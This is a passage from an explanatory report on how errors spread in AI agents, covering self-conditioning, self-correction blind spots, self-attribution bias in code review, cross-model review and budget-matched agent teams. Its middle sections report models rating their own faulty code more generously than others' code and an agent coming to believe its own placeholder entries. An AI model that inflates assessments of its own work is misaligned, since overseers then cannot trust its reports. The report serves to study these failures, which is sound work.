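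Models learn to continue a text in the way it has gone so far, so a run of mistakes makes another more likely. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Even a small drop in accuracy matters over a long task. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never recovers from an error, it completes t steps with probability pᵗ. At 99% accuracy per step, it has about an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 98%, it has the same chance of completing only 34.

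Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show self-conditioning, and were as accurate at turn 100 with an entirely wrong history as with a correct one. Their reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers, which may be why. For the other models, deleting the history helped, but a prompt to verify each answer only partly worked. Besides sums, self-conditioning also appeared in agents that did household tasks in a text game, answered research questions and shopped online.

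A memory file partly reverses the benefit of starting a new session, because it brings back some of the agent's earlier output, usually without the reasoning behind it. In the AI Village, o3 may have come to believe its own placeholders this way. But a model may treat notes differently from the errors in the running-total experiment, since those errors appeared as the model's own replies, while a note usually arrives as text that the software has loaded.

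### Whose mistake it appears to be

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models had difficulty correcting their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that their answers sometimes got worse when they tried. But a model may leave an error uncorrected because it lacks the knowledge to fix it or because it fails to use knowledge it has.

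Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tried to tell these cases apart. In the simplest example, the false statement that 1 + 1 is 3 appears either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continues. The wording is otherwise the same. Tsui defines the model's blind spot as

1 − (share of errors it corrects as its own) / (share it corrects as the user's).

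A model that corrects 90% of the user's errors and 30% of its own has a blind spot of 67%. The average blind spot for 14 models without reasoning was 64.5%, on questions ranging from trivial sums to difficult mathematics.

Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none. With reasoning turned off, Qwen3-32B recovered from 4.5% of the errors in its own replies. Adding the word "Wait" after the error raised this to 79%, and turning reasoning on raised it to 89%. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. Ordinary models learn how to respond from polished examples that rarely include corrections, while the examples for reasoning models include many.

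Tsui planted the errors, so the 64.5% figure overstates how much an agent would gain from seeing its own work as someone else's. When models saw mistakes they had made themselves, presented as the user's, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have missed the rest because they lacked the knowledge to recognize them. An invented entry in a shared record is more like these natural mistakes than like a planted error such as "1 + 1 is 3".

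In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested models on their own mistakes in a more realistic task. A model wrote a fix for a real software bug and rated the fix's correctness from 0 to 10, either in the same reply, in its next turn, or in a new context where the code appeared in a user's message. The probability that a randomly chosen working fix got a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one was 0.99 in a new context, 0.92 in the next turn and 0.89 in the same reply. The difference came mostly from generous ratings for faulty code.

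More reasoning did not reliably remove this bias, although reasoning nearly eliminated the blind spot in Tsui's study. The results may differ because Tsui's models encountered a planted error while still working toward an answer, whereas these models had already chosen an approach and finished the work.

The model's rating of the code depended on whether the code appeared in the conversation as the model's own output. Telling the model that it had written the code hardly affected the rating. This suggests that an agent could judge an entry signed with its own name fairly well if it does so outside the session that produced the entry.

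### What a review repairs and what it breaks

A fresh context makes a model less lenient, but the model may not find more errors. Song's experiment with 150 planted errors, described in the previous section, found no clear advantage for a fresh review over a single review in the original session. The first version of the paper reported an advantage, based on a run in which fresh reviews had an F1 score of 37.2%, but the next two runs scored 25.0% and 23.7%. The second review in the original session did worse, largely because it raised more false objections. Song planted the errors after the model had written the work, so the original session probably contained little reasoning that defended them. This may be why a fresh context mattered less here than in the test with bug fixes.

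False objections were also the main problem in an experiment with olympiad mathematics. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 52 of 100 problems. A reviewer read the end of each solution and accepted or rejected it. The writer could revise a rejected solution once.

When a second call to the same model reviewed the answers, it rejected 85% of the wrong ones but also 35% of the right ones. Accuracy rose to 58%, a gain that could be due to chance. A reviewer from another model family, gpt-oss-20b, rejected only 56% of the wrong answers, but it rejected just one right answer and raised accuracy to 64%. That was a clear improvement on no review, though not significantly better than review by the same model. Llama 3.1 8B, which could solve practically none of the problems itself, rejected two answers and changed no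 result.

The same-model review did little damage because the writer mostly ignored its false objections. The reviewer rejected 18 correct answers, and the writer changed three of them, all for the worse. A false objection in a shared record could do more harm because other agents would read it too.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, counted how many drafts a reviewer fixed and how many it broke on 116 programming problems. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but could not run code. It returned either the draft or its own corrected version.

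| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Wrong drafts repaired | Right drafts broken | Correct after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 84.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 82.8% |

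GPT-5.5 gained 13 percentage points from a review by the same model and 18 from a review by Claude, so most of the improvement did not require a different model. Claude gained nothing from its own review and lost almost nine points when GPT-5.5 reviewed its work.

A formula from Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, helps explain why the same reviewer can help one writer and harm another. The formula describes a round of discussion, but it works equally well for a review. Suppose a round turns a share a of the wrong answers into right ones and a share b of the right answers into wrong ones. If p is the accuracy beforehand, the change is

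(1 − p)a − pb,

which is positive only when p is below a / (a + b). A writer that is usually right has few errors to repair and many right answers to lose. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's drafts, it repaired 30% of the wrong ones and broke 12% of the right ones, so the review would have helped only a writer with an accuracy below about 71%. Claude's was 91%. For Claude's reviews of GPT-5.5, the limit is about 93%, well above GPT-5.5's accuracy of 72%. These limits are rough, since Claude produced only ten wrong drafts and a reviewer's rates will vary with the drafts it sees.

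Claude working alone also cost less than the best pair. It solved 91.4% of the problems at about 23 cents each, while GPT-5.5 with Claude as reviewer solved 89.7% at 44 cents each.

### Three readers and one error

Suppose three agents read a false entry and each has a 40% chance of catching it. If they succeed or fail independently, the error survives with probability 0.6³, or 21.6%. If they always fail together, it survives 60% of the time, as it would with one reader.

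Real readers fall between these extremes. In a simple model, all three behave as one reader with probability r and independently the rest of the time. Their errors then have a correlation of r, and the false entry survives with probability

0.6r + 0.216(1 − r).

The correlations that Chen measured for answers to questions, described in the previous section, allow a rough estimate of how often the error survives. It would survive 52% of the time at a correlation of 0.80, the figure for repeated answers from one model, and 38% of the time at 0.42, the figure for different models of similar accuracy. Three copies of one model would therefore catch about 48% of such errors, compared with 78% for independent readers.

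Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, measured how much two reviewers' findings overlapped on the same 150 planted errors. Two fresh reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. The two reviews in the mixed pair found 37% and 43% individually, so they would have found about 64% together if their successes had been independent.

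The mixed pair's advantage may have come more from GPT-5.4's skill than from combining models. On the 29 pieces of work with complete results, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52% of the errors and the mixed pair found 57%, a difference that could be due to chance. The scoring may also have favoured GPT-5.4, because a program gave credit partly for matching keywords in a Korean answer key, and Claude wrote 20 of its first 30 reviews in English.

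### Teams with the same budget

Reviewers and debaters use extra compute that a single agent could also use. Three agents that speak for two rounds make about six calls to a model. If that team does better than a single answer, the reason may be the discussion or the additional attempts.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gave single agents and teams the same total budget, about 4,800 tokens of reasoning per attempt. It tested 260 combinations of model, task and agent arrangement. The tasks were web research, financial analysis, crafting objects in Minecraft, office work, repairing software and operating a computer through typed commands.

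The teams had four arrangements. In the independent arrangement, agents worked alone and a final step joined their answers without comparing them or taking a vote. In the decentralised one, the agents debated. In the centralised one, a coordinator assigned work and checked the results. The hybrid one combined a coordinator with direct messages between the other agents.

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Failure rate relative to a single agent | Reported error amplification |
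|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The last column estimates, from the tokens in the agents' logs, how much extra work resulted from failures of coordination, so the 17.2 for independent teams does not mean that they made 17 times as many mistakes. To compare mistakes, one can use the ratio of a team's failure rate to the single agent's, which Kim and colleagues put at about 1.1 to 1.3. The average completion rates give the lower ratios in the third column, where only the independent teams are clearly worse than a single agent. The amplification figure in the last column did not significantly predict performance once the researchers accounted for the other features of a team.

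A separate count of factual errors gives better evidence that checking works. Teams in which members or a coordinator checked the work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than single agents, while teams whose members worked independently made 4.6% more. But the teams that checked their work completed only about as many tasks as single agents, because communication took up much of their budget. They needed 3.6 to 6.2 times as many turns.

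The results behind these averages vary widely by task. In financial analysis, centralised teams scored 63.1% and single agents 34.9%. The agents could research news, company filings and operations separately, and the coordinator then combined their findings. In the Minecraft task, where each step depends on the one before, single agents scored 56.8% and the four kinds of team scored between 17.0% and 34.6%. In one example, one agent looked up a recipe, another checked an inventory that all of them could already see, and a third carried out the only step that needed an agent.

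Teams also helped less on tasks where a single agent already did well, particularly above a success rate of about 45%. All the models in this experiment are more than a year old, so current agents probably exceed that rate on more tasks.

In other comparisons, the single agent uses its extra computing to answer repeatedly. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi examined nine published studies and found 123 cases in which a team beat one answer from a single model. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single model answered several times and took a vote. Across one set of 14 comparisons, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a vote among five answers 74.7% and a debate among five agents 71.5%. The vote used the debaters' opening answers, so the debate took more computing, but it was about three points less accurate. The debates with one misled agent, described earlier, also did no better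 than a vote.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared single agents with multi-agent systems given the same number of reasoning tokens. It tested four models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini families on questions that required combining several facts. With only 100 tokens, hardly enough to reason at all, a debate averaged 37.0% and a single agent 29.0%. With 500 tokens, the debate averaged 38.0% and the single agent 39.0%. At every budget above the smallest, the single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best.

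They also offer a theoretical reason. Let C be the full context of a single agent, M the messages that agents derive from it, and Y the right answer. Because M depends on Y only through C, information theory guarantees that

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. An ideal reader of the full context can always do at least as well as an ideal reader of the messages. In the payment example, the agent that read the documentation had everything it needed to reject the invented limit, while the agent that read only its note did not.

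Unlike ideal readers, real models overlook facts in long or cluttered contexts, so a team that divides up the text may recover more of them. The argument also assumes that one agent could have the full context, but when agents search different sources, none of them has all the evidence until they share it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that, without outside feedback, communication can add information only if the agents hold different evidence. Different evidence is not enough by itself, however. In an experiment where each agent held part of the information the group needed, debates scored lower than random guessing among the four options.

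### A second agent, a fresh context or new evidence

These results suggest that checking the invented request limit in a fresh context would help if the author had been defending a figure it could identify as wrong, as GPT-4 could with most of its false justifications. That check requires only another call to the same model, not a team. But a fresh copy has no more information about the payment service than the author had.

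A second agent that runs on a different model may have better knowledge or notice different things. In the review experiments, a weaker reviewer made a strong writer's code worse, which suggests choosing the second agent for its accuracy, including how rarely it objects to correct work. Teams seem most useful when their members can gather different evidence, as in the financial task. If they all read the same entry, several attempts by a single agent, followed by a vote, may work as well and cost less.

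New evidence can help an agent whether it works alone or in a team. Suppose a single agent opens the documentation 80% of the time before relying on an entry, and the documentation always exposes a false entry. The error then survives 20% of the time, compared with about 22% for three independent readers who each catch 40% of errors and have no access to the documentation. With three copies of one model, it would survive 52% of the time by the rough estimate above. Sending 200 requests in a minute would be an even better check, because documentation can be out of date.

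The reviewing experiments support this only indirectly, because they mostly tested what a model can find by reading. Huang and colleagues found that self-correction fails when the model gets no outside feedback. Access to outside information may also explain why the claim checker in the six agent frameworks beat self-reflection, since it had a knowledge base. Xiang and colleagues kept their reviewers from running code, so the gains of 13 and 18 points came from rereading alone. Letting the writer run tests on its own draft, without a reviewer, would show how much of that gain a single agent could get from evidence.
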